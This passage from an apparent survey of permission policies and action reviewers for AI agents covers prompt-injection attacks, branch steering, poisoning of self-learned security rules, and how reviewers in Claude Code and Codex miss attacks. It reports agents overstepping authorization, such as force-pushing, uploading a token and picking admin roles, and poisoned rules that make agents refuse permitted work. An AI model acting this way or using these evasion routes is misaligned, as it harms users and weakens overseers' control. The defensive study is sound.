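CoDA fixes a policy for each task before the agent starts. A language model selects the permitted tools and the kinds of constraint to apply, using only the user's request, the tool descriptions and definitions of the available constraints. For a request to refund a particular bank account, Claude Opus 5 allowed the agent only to look up transactions and send money, and restricted payments to that account. Selecting a policy took five to nine seconds on average.

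Cardei and colleagues compared these policies with ones that people had checked and revised over several rounds. They used AgentDojo's fixed attacks and adaptive attacks, in which the attacker had up to 100 attempts to refine an injection. The table shows the results for banking tasks with DiffusionGemma, the stronger of the two diffusion models in the main tests.

| Who wrote the policy | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under adaptive attack |
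|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No policy | 7.5% | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| People, revising a draft | 0% | 0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3% | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.3% | 9.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 52.1% |

The attackers could not change the policies, but they raised their success rate from about 1.5% to about 10% by refining their injections. They got better at leading the agent to harmful calls that the policies already permitted. A developer who tested only the fixed attacks would have greatly underestimated how often attacks could succeed under these policies.

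One gap in CoDA may explain many of these breaches. In banking tasks, CoDA can restrict who gets paid if the user's request identifies the recipient. If the recipient's details must come from a file, CoDA drops the restriction and the agent can pay anyone. Slack tasks have a similar gap, but in travel and office tasks CoDA withholds the action until an approved source supplies the missing value. Across both diffusion models, every breach of a model-written policy occurred in banking or Slack tasks. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

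The human-checked policies prevented every attack despite the gap, probably because they permitted fewer tools. The agent also completed fewer banking tasks under them, so the model-written policies may have been useful partly because of the same excess permissions that attackers exploited. Cardei and colleagues treat the human-checked policies as an upper bound on quality, because some revisions relied on test results that a developer would not have for a new request.

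### Requests that nobody can scope in advance

A better generator can fix some of these problems, but not all of them. Let N(u, c) be the calls that the agent needs to complete request u when the untrusted content is c. A policy fixed in advance can guarantee that the task succeeds only if

N(u, c) ⊆ G(u, ∅) for every legitimate c

The policy for "Email Bob the summary" can be narrow because the recipient is the same whatever the documents contain. The policy for "Reply to anything urgent" must permit mail to everyone who might legitimately send an urgent message, and the policy for "Do what my manager's email says" must cover everything the manager might reasonably ask for. On any given day, the agent needs only a few of the tool calls these broader policies permit, but an attacker who misleads it can use any of them.

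The developer can permit fewer calls and accept that some legitimate tasks will fail. A more capable model can't avoid this choice, because the missing information is in an email it isn't allowed to read. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation of Conseca, and Foerster and colleagues say the same of CaMeL. In Conseca's test, the task of following urgent emails was also the only one in which the policy permitted forwarding. Allowing it was reasonable, since the user had delegated the choice to the emails, but a stranger could exploit the same permission by sending a message that looked urgent.

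Trusted information can sometimes clarify a vague request. "Sort out my invoices" doesn't specify the accounts or amounts, but the generator could take them from the order and supplier records or ask the user before starting. If only the untrusted email contains the answer, the system can read the email and then ask the user, as AirGapAgent and IBAC do. It can also revise the policy during the task, as Progent does, but this lets untrusted content influence the policy again.

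### A misled agent can work within the rules

Conseca and IBAC keep untrusted content away from the policy generator, but the agent still reads it. An attacker who takes control of the agent can do anything the rules permit. Under the urgent-email policy, for example, the agent could send false information to everyone at the company.

Supporters of the design reply that the rules limit the damage. In one of IBAC's tests, the user asked where a dinner was taking place, and a prompt injection led the agent to try to create a calendar event. IBAC blocked ten attempts because the user's request justified only reading the calendar. The agent then stopped trying and answered the question. This argument is convincing when the rules are narrow, but less so for IBAC's permissive setting, where some rules covered what the attacker wanted.

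Rules that check each action separately can also miss a harmful series, such as a flood of individually harmless emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose rules that depend on earlier actions, but Conseca does not have them.

CaMeL is a stronger defense because its planner never reads untrusted content, so an injection can't take control of the planner. The attacker can still affect the values used by the program the planner writes and the branch it follows. Foerster and colleagues call the second attack branch steering. They showed that misleading elements on a web page could make the model that reads the screen report the wrong thing, which sent the agent down a path the attacker preferred. Neither comparing the screen with the page's underlying code nor asking a second model reliably prevented this. The attacker could choose only among paths the planner had written, but a path that handles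 pop-ups can still lead to a malicious site if the pop-up is fake.

Data policies can limit such attacks when a tool has a clear meaning, such as sending a payment. They are much less useful for a mouse click, which might pay a bill or close a window depending on where it lands. The policies also depend on labels that can be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified in CaMeL's interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined which value the program chose. Rajani and colleagues illustrated this problem with the choice between 41 and 42.

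The test results don't show which design best balances these risks, because the researchers used different tasks, models and attacks. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) say that systems such as Conseca and Progent are hard to compare without a shared formal basis.

In the invoice task, the supplier record matters more than the choice among these designs. Any of them could restrict the payment to account A if the record lists it. A new supplier's account isn't in the record, so no design can restrict the payment to it in advance.

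## What if the task needs more permissions partway through?

Handling the new supplier's invoice is one of many tasks whose details the agent learns only while working. *Trident* (2026) proposes a design for such tasks. According to the paper, no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's when the request specifies only where to look, as in "do whatever this email says."

Designs that fix everything in advance do badly on these tasks. In 43 of the 45 tasks in ReplanInject, a benchmark that *Trident* introduced, part of the plan depends on something the agent reads. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem also arises in simpler tasks. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, had a model plan AgentDojo tasks from the user's request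 and a list of tools. At least 15% of the tasks needed a tool the plan had left out.

The system could add permissions after the agent reads the document, but the same tool result can contain both legitimate and hostile reasons for adding them. Suppose a caterer's email contains an invoice for a company event and a request for the guests' dietary needs. The caterer may need that information, or an attacker may have inserted the request to obtain personal data. In either case, the request comes from the same inbox and looks like part of the job.

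### A to-do list that arrives by email

Progent, as described earlier, lets a model rewrite the permissions while the agent works through an emailed to-do list. In Shi and colleagues' full example, the policy goes through five versions:

| Policy | When the system adopts it | What the agent may do | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | After the user's request | Search for the to-do email | First policy |
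| P2 | After the agent reads the list | Also use the mail and Slack tools the list calls for | Widening |
| P3 | After the agent finds the user's Slack name | Post on Slack only to that name | Narrowing |
| P4 | After the third step | Same as P3 | None |
| P5 | After the fourth step | Same as P3 | None |

In the fourth step, the agent tries to send an email, which is not on the list. The monitor blocks the call and returns an error message that repeats the user's original request, and the agent finishes the task in the fifth step.

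The risky change is from P1 to P2, because the model adds tools based on an email. The model has to recognise that the user delegated the choice of tools to the author of the to-do list, but not to anyone else who writes to that inbox.

Progent reduces this risk by splitting each update into two steps. A model first decides whether an update might be needed, based on the user's request, the available tools and the call the agent has just made. It does not see the result of that call, so hostile text in the result cannot affect this decision. If an update might be needed, the model reads the result and writes a new policy. An attacker's text can influence this policy, so Progent compares it with the old one before adopting it.

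### How a solver recognises a widening

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P permits. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), which includes the case where nothing changes. Otherwise it permits at least one new call and is a widening.

To compare the sets of calls that the old and new policies permit, Progent translates both policies into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. It cannot list the calls because a single text argument can take an enormous number of values. A policy permits a call if none of its "forbid" rules match the arguments and at least one of its "allow" rules does. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy permits and the old one does not. If it finds none for any tool, the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Any other update needs approval.

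Suppose the current policy permits payments of up to €4,200 to account A. Lowering the limit to €3,900 narrows the policy. Replacing the rule with permission to pay €10 to account B widens it, even though the amount is far smaller, because the old policy permitted no payment to B. An update that removes ten tools and adds one recipient also widens the policy.

This check gives Progent a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. Between one approved widening and the next, the permitted sets can only stay the same or shrink:

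A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

If the approver refuses every widening, the agent never gains permissions beyond its first policy, which the system wrote from trusted text. Progent then satisfies the no-widening condition discussed earlier. Each approval starts a new sequence from a larger set of permissions, and the guarantee does not cover how that set was chosen. The solver can show that P2 adds a Slack tool, but not whether the tool was added because of the user's to-do list or because of an attacker.

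The check also makes wrongly removed permissions hard to restore. If a misleading email causes the model to remove a permission the task needs, adding it back counts as widening the model's permissions and requires approval.

### What happens under each approval setting

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and automatically approved every widening of permissions to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and rules written by people reduced the rate to zero.

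They then compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Narrowings | Widenings | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---:|
| No updates | Ignored | Ignored | 2.5% |
| Automatic refusal | Applied | Refused | Below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Applied | Approved | 1.0% |
| Human review | Applied | Reviewed | 0% |

Approving everything was safer than keeping the first policy unchanged, probably because most updates tightened the rules, for example by allowing only the right recipient once the agent had found it. Only 6% of updates widened the rules and needed approval.

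These results depend heavily on the benchmark. According to *Trident*, the plan depends on what the agent reads in only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, so Progent has little need to widen permissions in most of the others. On those 20 tasks, with every update approved, up to 14.4% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model. The 6% figure doesn't measure how often a user would be asked for approval. In the same tests, which used other models, Progent made between 1.06 and 1.62 approval requests per attacked AgentDojo run.

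Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy writer, again with automatic approval. Some injections contained requests for the permissions the attack needed, and an automated search tool refined others. The researchers report that these attacks raised the success rate only marginally. In an earlier version of the paper, the most effective adaptive attack raised the overall rate from 2.2% to 4.0%, but one attack raised the rate for banking tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%.

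### The approver inherits the problem

Shi and colleagues found that no attacks succeeded under human review, but they assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments without restricting the recipient and would reject any update that added a malicious address. Such a reviewer would stop most attacks almost by definition. A real reviewer would have to work out whether an address was malicious, often from the same email that misled the model.

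*Trident* tested Progent on ReplanInject with four models. Each task had two attacker goals and four styles of injection, including one with a request for the policy writer to permit the attacker's call. When every policy update was approved, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. If a user had rejected every request that named the attacker's target, such as an account number, between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks would still have succeeded, because the attacker's call ran without any such request appearing first.

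This can happen when a policy permits a tool without restricting its most important argument. A user who approves "send payments" to settle a caterer's invoice has also approved payments to a thief, even though the request didn't include a thief's account. Shi and colleagues imagine a reviewer who would refuse such a broad payment rule, which helps explain why their result was zero. A reviewer therefore has to judge everything a new rule permits, including calls that nobody has proposed yet.

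The result comes from a competitor that also designed the benchmark, so the exact gap deserves some caution. But the weakness follows from how Progent works, and Villa and colleagues had already identified it. They objected that the update step depends on a model ignoring malicious instructions in the tool output it reads. They recommended having a separate model evaluate updates in isolation from the agent. They did not discuss the solver's comparison, which prevents a corrupted update from widening permissions unnoticed but cannot stop an approver from accepting the update.

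Progent offers one limit that does not depend on the approver. Developers, organisations and users can write fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones, and no update can allow a call that the fixed rules forbid. Shi and colleagues deliberately left such prohibitions out of their AgentDojo test, so a company that forbade payments to unknown accounts might do better than their results suggest. However, it would need another way to pay new suppliers.

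### Leaving a gap in the policy for a named source

Sapien, the Google system, avoids many updates by writing rules that account in advance for what the agent will learn. Its monitor allows a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, match the start of a permitted sequence.

A rule can also refer to results that do not exist yet. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first and stores the result. It then permits a payment only if the recipient is a sender in the past week's transactions and the amount also appears there. The payment becomes available partway through the task, but the generator wrote the condition for it before the agent read anything, so the transaction data can affect whether the condition is met but cannot change the condition itself.

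A to-do list is harder because the policy generator cannot predict which tools the list will require. Tiffany and colleagues handle this by leaving a gap in the policy, which they call a hole. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a list at a particular web address, the first policy permits only fetching that page. The generator then reads the page and writes the missing part of the policy.

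In the example, the page lists two jobs: forwarding an Acme invoice to the accounting department and emailing Alice a summary of some notes. The new rules let the agent forward one email and send one new email, each to a fixed recipient. They also require the agent to find the invoice before forwarding it and read the notes before writing to Alice. Without the hole, the first policy would have had to permit every tool after the agent fetched the page.

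Some conditions need a judgement about meaning, such as whether the email to Alice faithfully summarises the notes. For these, Sapien gives a language model the two texts and a yes-or-no question. An injection in the notes might fool this model, but the model's answer can only add a restriction. A wrong "yes" would let a misleading summary through, but only to Alice.

### When the named source is untrusted

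Sapien depends on policy integrity, Tiffany and colleagues' term for the informal requirement that the policy reflect the user's intent. They protect it mainly by keeping outside text away from the generator. They argue that filling a hole from a web page is compatible with policy integrity, despite seeming to break this protection, because a user who hands the task over to a page has in effect made its text part of the request. They also argue that anyone who can edit the user's to-do list doesn't need a prompt injection, because they can add a task directly.

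This argument is convincing for a list that only the user can edit, but weaker for an email or a shared document, where the user may trust one author and not another. A user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in a manager's email has delegated to the manager, but probably not to a stranger whose message the manager forwarded. If the generator reads the whole email, the stranger's text can add permissions too.

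Whether filling the hole violates the no-widening condition depends on the baseline. The completed policy is much narrower than one that permits every tool after the fetch, but it is wider than what the agent could do before it read the page, and the page's author determined how it widened. The first baseline is right only if the user meant to authorise anything the page might say.

Sapien still gives outsiders fewer opportunities to influence the rules than Progent does with automatic approval. Progent's policy writer may read the result of any call that its first step marks as relevant, so a hostile message can affect the rules even if the user never mentioned it. Sapien's generator reads only the source designated for the hole.

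### How much a fully hijacked agent could do

Tiffany and colleagues gave the attacker complete control of the agent in their tests, so they checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal, rather than how often an injection fools an agent. They also assumed that every yes-or-no check returned "yes" and that a hole filled from attacker-controlled text permitted everything. They trusted only the first policy and any holes filled from clean data.

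Under these assumptions, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model that wrote the policies. A simpler policy that only listed the permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. The list helped much less on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, because the attacks used tools the task required. In tests of 40 attacks per model, Sapien ruled out 62–85% and the list ruled out 22–35%. On the full set of 212 attacks, which the researchers ran with only one model, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the list 32.4%.

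The attacks that Sapien did not rule out fell into three groups:

| Why the policy permitted the attack | Share on AgentDojo | Share on Toolathlon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Telling it from the task required a judgement about meaning | 82.1% | 84% |
| The policy was looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left read-only tools unrestricted | 16.1% | None reported |

Most attacks in the first group target what the agent writes. One Toolathlon goal was to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. The policy rightly permitted the agent to write that file, so the file's location didn't reveal the attack. This group also includes tasks where the user told the agent to follow instructions in text the attacker controlled. One AgentDojo goal was only to get a certain sentence into the agent's answer, and it accounted for 36% of the attacks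 that the policies permitted in AgentDojo. Sapien can't block it because answering the user involves no tool call.

A better policy generator could therefore remove only a small share of the attacks on AgentDojo, and perhaps a larger share on Toolathlon. One loose Toolathlon policy fixed a file's folder but not its name, so an attacker could change other files in the folder.

These rates are not comparable with Progent's 1.0%, because GPT-4o ignored many injections without any help, whereas the Sapien test assumes that the agent resists none. Sapien's remaining 5–7% is the share of attacks that its policies would permit.

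With the policies, the agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The policies also took 43–100 seconds to write, and filling a hole took another 74–196 seconds, a long wait when an unprotected agent finishes the task in about a minute or less. The delay matters less for long tasks. On Toolathlon, Sapien increased the average time from 548 to 679 seconds.

### Filling gaps only from trusted records

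*Trident* also leaves gaps in its policies, but software fills them only from trusted records. In its version of the caterer example, an administrator's rule permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. When the agent looks up the caterer, ordinary code copies the account number from the record into the rule. The email can influence which vendor the agent looks up and how much it pays, up to the limit, but it cannot supply the account number.

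The model that writes the policies reads neither tool results nor the agent's requests for more permissions. *Trident* argues that hostile content the agent has read may already have shaped those requests, so a model that responded to them could be influenced indirectly. If the agent proposes a call outside the task's rules, the system asks the user to approve that exact call, and the approval applies only once. Only the user can request a lasting change to the rules. A model drafts the change from the user's own words, and the user confirms it. Neither an approval nor a change can exceed the administrator's overall policy.

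The model that plans the agent's actions does not read untrusted text. It queries another model, which picks from a fixed set of answers, and the system counts the information in each answer. A yes or no carries one bit, while a choice among three vendors carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With a total budget of b bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action if everything else is held fixed. *Trident* proves this bound, but the bound is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits on such answers, and a budget of that size would allow more than 500,000 courses of action. The budgets never restricted the main tests, so the low attack rates came from the policies, the isolation of the planner and the user's decisions.

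When the user approved every request, 3.4–4.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded. None succeeded when the user rejected every request that named the attacker's target. The agent completed 54–74% of tasks under attack, compared with 34–69% for Progent. But it completed only 22–41% of the 18 tasks where the content determined which actions to take, mostly because the planner chose the wrong record or tool, or the reading model gave a wrong answer. On the three tasks that told the agent to do whatever a document said, 14–28% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything, because an attacker's instruction in such a document looks just like the instructions the user wanted the agent to follow.

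### Making exceptions to a fixed plan

Other designs keep the original plan and handle exceptions one at a time. Shavit has a model write an intent graph from the user's request and the list of available tools. The graph records the steps of the task, their order, the tools each step may use, and any argument values the request fixes. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the graph. Text the agent reads later cannot enlarge the graph, but the graph is often too small for the task.

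Shavit tested it on logs of an older GPT-4o agent, assuming for simplicity that a flagged call would end the attack. Attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the system also flagged at least one call in 40% of attack-free tasks. Many of those calls only looked up the user's own data. Exempting such lookups reduced false alarms without letting through more harmful actions, since the system still checked every attempt to change or send something. Web page fetches still had to be checked because the address can carry data out.

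A reviewing model then checked the remaining flagged calls. It was given the request, the graph and the earlier calls, but no tool results. It allowed 22% of the harmless calls and none of the 242 harmful ones in one version of the system, and 25% of the harmless calls and none of the 226 harmful ones in another. With lookups exempt, the review lowered the share of attack-free tasks with a flagged call from 27.6% to 21.1% in the less strict version.

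The perfect record on harmful calls is weak evidence about a determined attacker, because Shavit did not test attacks designed to persuade the reviewing model. That model never reads the malicious email, but it does read the arguments of each call, which the agent may have copied from the email. Hiding the tool results from the model also makes legitimate calls harder to approve. In the invoice task, the model would see an account number but could not check whether it came from the supplier record. A small live trial with a newer agent could not show whether the defence stops attacks, because none of the 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence.

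In *ToolFence*, the judge model also decides on new permissions. When the judge approves a blocked call, the system issues a permission for that task rather than running the call immediately, and the agent must propose the call again. The second attempt still has to pass the checks on arguments, evidence and the stage of the task.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the agent a larger role by letting it start with a few permissions and acquire more within limits set by its owner. Each permission carries a penalty that the agent can see when it plans. The penalty is higher for more powerful permissions, for those closer to mandatory safety limits, and for repeated requests. This gives a well-behaved agent a reason to choose the less powerful tool and to release permissions it no longer needs. A hijacked agent might accept the penalty,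 so protection against an attacker would come mainly from the owner's limits.

### Security rules that learn the wrong lesson

An attacker can also influence permissions across tasks if the system learns from experience. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studies a defence called SED. After each task, a model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it judges that the agent did, another model writes a general rule against such behaviour, which SED stores and applies to later tasks.

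Five direct attempts to corrupt this process all failed. For example, false reports of harm in tool results never fooled the judging model in ten tries, because it based its decision on what the agent had done. A real incident was more effective. An injection led the agent to add an outsider to a private Slack channel, and SED correctly recognised the harm. But the rule it learned was often too broad, treating membership changes as dangerous even when the user had requested them.

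After one such incident, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks, down from 50 of 50. In a second set of runs, it completed 52%. Unrelated tasks still succeeded, and all 60 further injection attempts failed. The attacker had made the system refuse its own users without gaining any permission. The rule also stayed in memory during later harmless use, although its effect weakened.

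Noor and Jiang tried two remedies in the second set of runs. Showing the rule writer a similar but legitimate request raised the success rate to 82%, and testing each new rule on made-up legitimate requests raised it to 88%. In some of the remaining failures, the rule correctly exempted the user's own requests but the agent refused them anyway. The attack works only if the agent follows the first injection, and three newer models did not follow it.

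SED showed the same fault without an attacker when its judge mistook ordinary actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, for harmful ones. A system that learned what to permit could make the opposite mistake and turn approval of one payment into a rule allowing all similar payments. Noor and Jiang did not test this, but that mistake would be more dangerous because an attacker would gain permissions instead of causing refusals.

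### Who can cause a widening?

An outsider's text can lead the agent to propose a new action in all of these designs. They differ in who can turn that proposal into a permission:

| Design | Who can cause a widening | Limit on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, automatic refusal | Nobody | The first policy |
| Progent, automatic approval | Anyone whose text reaches the policy writer | Fixed rules, if someone has written them |
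| Progent, human review | The reviewer | The same fixed rules |
| Sapien | The author of the source the user named | The part of the policy outside the hole |
| Intent graph with a reviewing model | The reviewing model | The flagged call and its step in the plan |
| *ToolFence* | The host system or a reviewing model | One task and a budget |
| *Trident* | The user, or a trusted record that fills a gap | The administrator's policy |
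| Elastic least privilege | The agent | The owner's limits |

For the new supplier's invoice, Progent's policy writer could propose a rule for the account in the email, and the approver would have to decide whether the account was genuine. Sapien could accept the account if the user had told the agent to take the payment details from that invoice, and a forged invoice would then succeed. An intent graph might leave the account unrestricted, in which case the payment would never reach the reviewing model. Under *Trident's* example policy, the system would refuse the payment without asking the user, because the account is not in the vendor records. Someone would have to verify the supplier and add the account before the agent could pay.

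## How well do deployed reviewers judge what the user has authorised?

Few companies keep verified records of everything an agent might touch, and most users don't want to check every action themselves, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models review actions in their products. A reviewer's accuracy matters even when nobody is attacking, because an attacker can exploit the mistakes it makes on ordinary requests.

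### Predicting what users would share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine they were training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, choosing "always", "never", or a yes or no that applied only once. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data the tool did not need.

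The researchers then tried to predict the "always" and "never" answers. Their system gave a language model the person's earlier answers, a short description of the person, and predictions based on people who had answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions correctly. Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of these, so a system that always predicted yes would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any earlier answers, the system's accuracy was only 66.9%, although it still refused most of what people had refused. With answers to one to four questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

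Overall accuracy does not show how often a system shares data that people would refuse to share, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The full system would have shared the data in 15.2% of the decisions where people had refused. It was more accurate when it could leave hard cases to the user, reaching 94.4% on the quarter of decisions where it was most confident. It was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it withheld details that people would have shared.

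The test was easier than real use because Wu and colleagues left out every answer that applied only once, which were probably the cases where people were least sure. The test also measured agreement with users, who often shared too much. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a predictor that matched them perfectly would do so just as often. The test did not include any attempts to manipulate the predictor.

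### Agents that overstep without an attacker

A user's preferences about data do not settle whether a request covers a particular action. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed a request when nothing stops them. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum, and the agent posts the user's code there in a reply.

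Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent did something outside its authorisation in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its judgements about authorisation.

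In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped what the user had authorised more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a malicious injection (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not, but this does not show that asking caused the difference.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures, so their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. Agents may overstep less often in ordinary work. On these tasks, the true rate could also be higher than the one measured, because the judge looked only for specific actions listed in advance. The study didn't test reviewers, but it shows that they would have plenty of overstepping to catch even without an attacker.

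### What auto mode's reviewer reads

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and actions covered by the user's own allow rules run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, which developers can inspect through version control. The reviewer decides on everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Claude Code sets aside allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

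The reviewer first gives a one-word answer and is told to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, some exceptions, and rules for interpreting what the user has said. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so asking "can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix.

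Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose because the agent could use it to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removes the tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

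Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer read the prose and tool results as well, it did worse on overreaching actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Removing the tool results prevents the reviewer from checking where the agent got its information. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

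An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instructions then appear in the subagent's history where the user's messages would normally be. A reviewer that read only that history would treat those instructions as the user's own, much as CaMeL's agents did with messages from their coordinator. Anthropic therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with the user's real request. A second check covers everything the subagent did, because the subagent may have been misled by something it read. If this check finds a problem, the main agent receives the results with a warning.

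When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user.

Anthropic has since extended auto mode beyond the four plans mentioned earlier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. A code repository cannot turn on auto mode through its settings file. If those settings select the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code uses manual approval instead.

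### Real consent, stretched too far

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates from three tests of its own:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Leak missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" because the 52 actions came from real sessions in which an agent was trying to help and went too far.

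In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly accepted a real signal of consent that did not cover the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic rewrote the reviewer's instructions to try to correct this, but every version did more harm than good.

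These are the stretched signals described earlier, but here no outsider arranged them. An attacker could exploit this weakness without forging the user's consent, as in the attack on Gemini's memory.

Anthropic's incident log from before auto mode includes examples of agents acting on loose instructions. One agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading a request, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic later described three actions that auto mode had blocked inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another chose a role with full administrative control when the user wanted read-only access to billing. The third action would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of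 processors.

### What a 17% miss rate means in use

The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) of 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a reviewer to notice too.

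The effect of these rates depends on how often agents overreach, which Anthropic's figures do not show. The table applies the 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate to 10,000 actions under three assumptions about how many of them overreach.

| Overreaching actions | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
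| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

If ten actions in 10,000 overreach, five out of six blocks are false alarms, even though the reviewer wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250. This would be a serious problem if every block interrupted the user, who would soon learn to dismiss the interruptions. In auto mode, the agent only has to make one more attempt after most false alarms. The number of misses is less certain than it appears in the table. The interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 30%, so the reviewer could miss anywhere from about one to three of the ten overreaching actions.

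This arithmetic doesn't apply to an attack, because an attacker chooses which actions to steer the agent towards and has every reason to pick ones the reviewer tends to miss. The reviewer's average miss rate on accidental mistakes may therefore greatly underestimate its miss rate under attack.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. It needs approval to do anything outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to grant that approval. The mode does not enlarge the sandbox, and the reviewer never examines what Codex does inside it.

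The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's does. Its input usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. The extra information may help it find out where an account number came from, but may also include text written by an attacker.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions to illustrate how auto-review works at OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in three. Since the reviewer approves about 99% of what reaches it, much of the protection must come from the sandbox.

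On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories: running outside code, stealing secrets, and uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic took its 52 cases from real sessions. OpenAI's own testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company does not present Auto-review as a guarantee.

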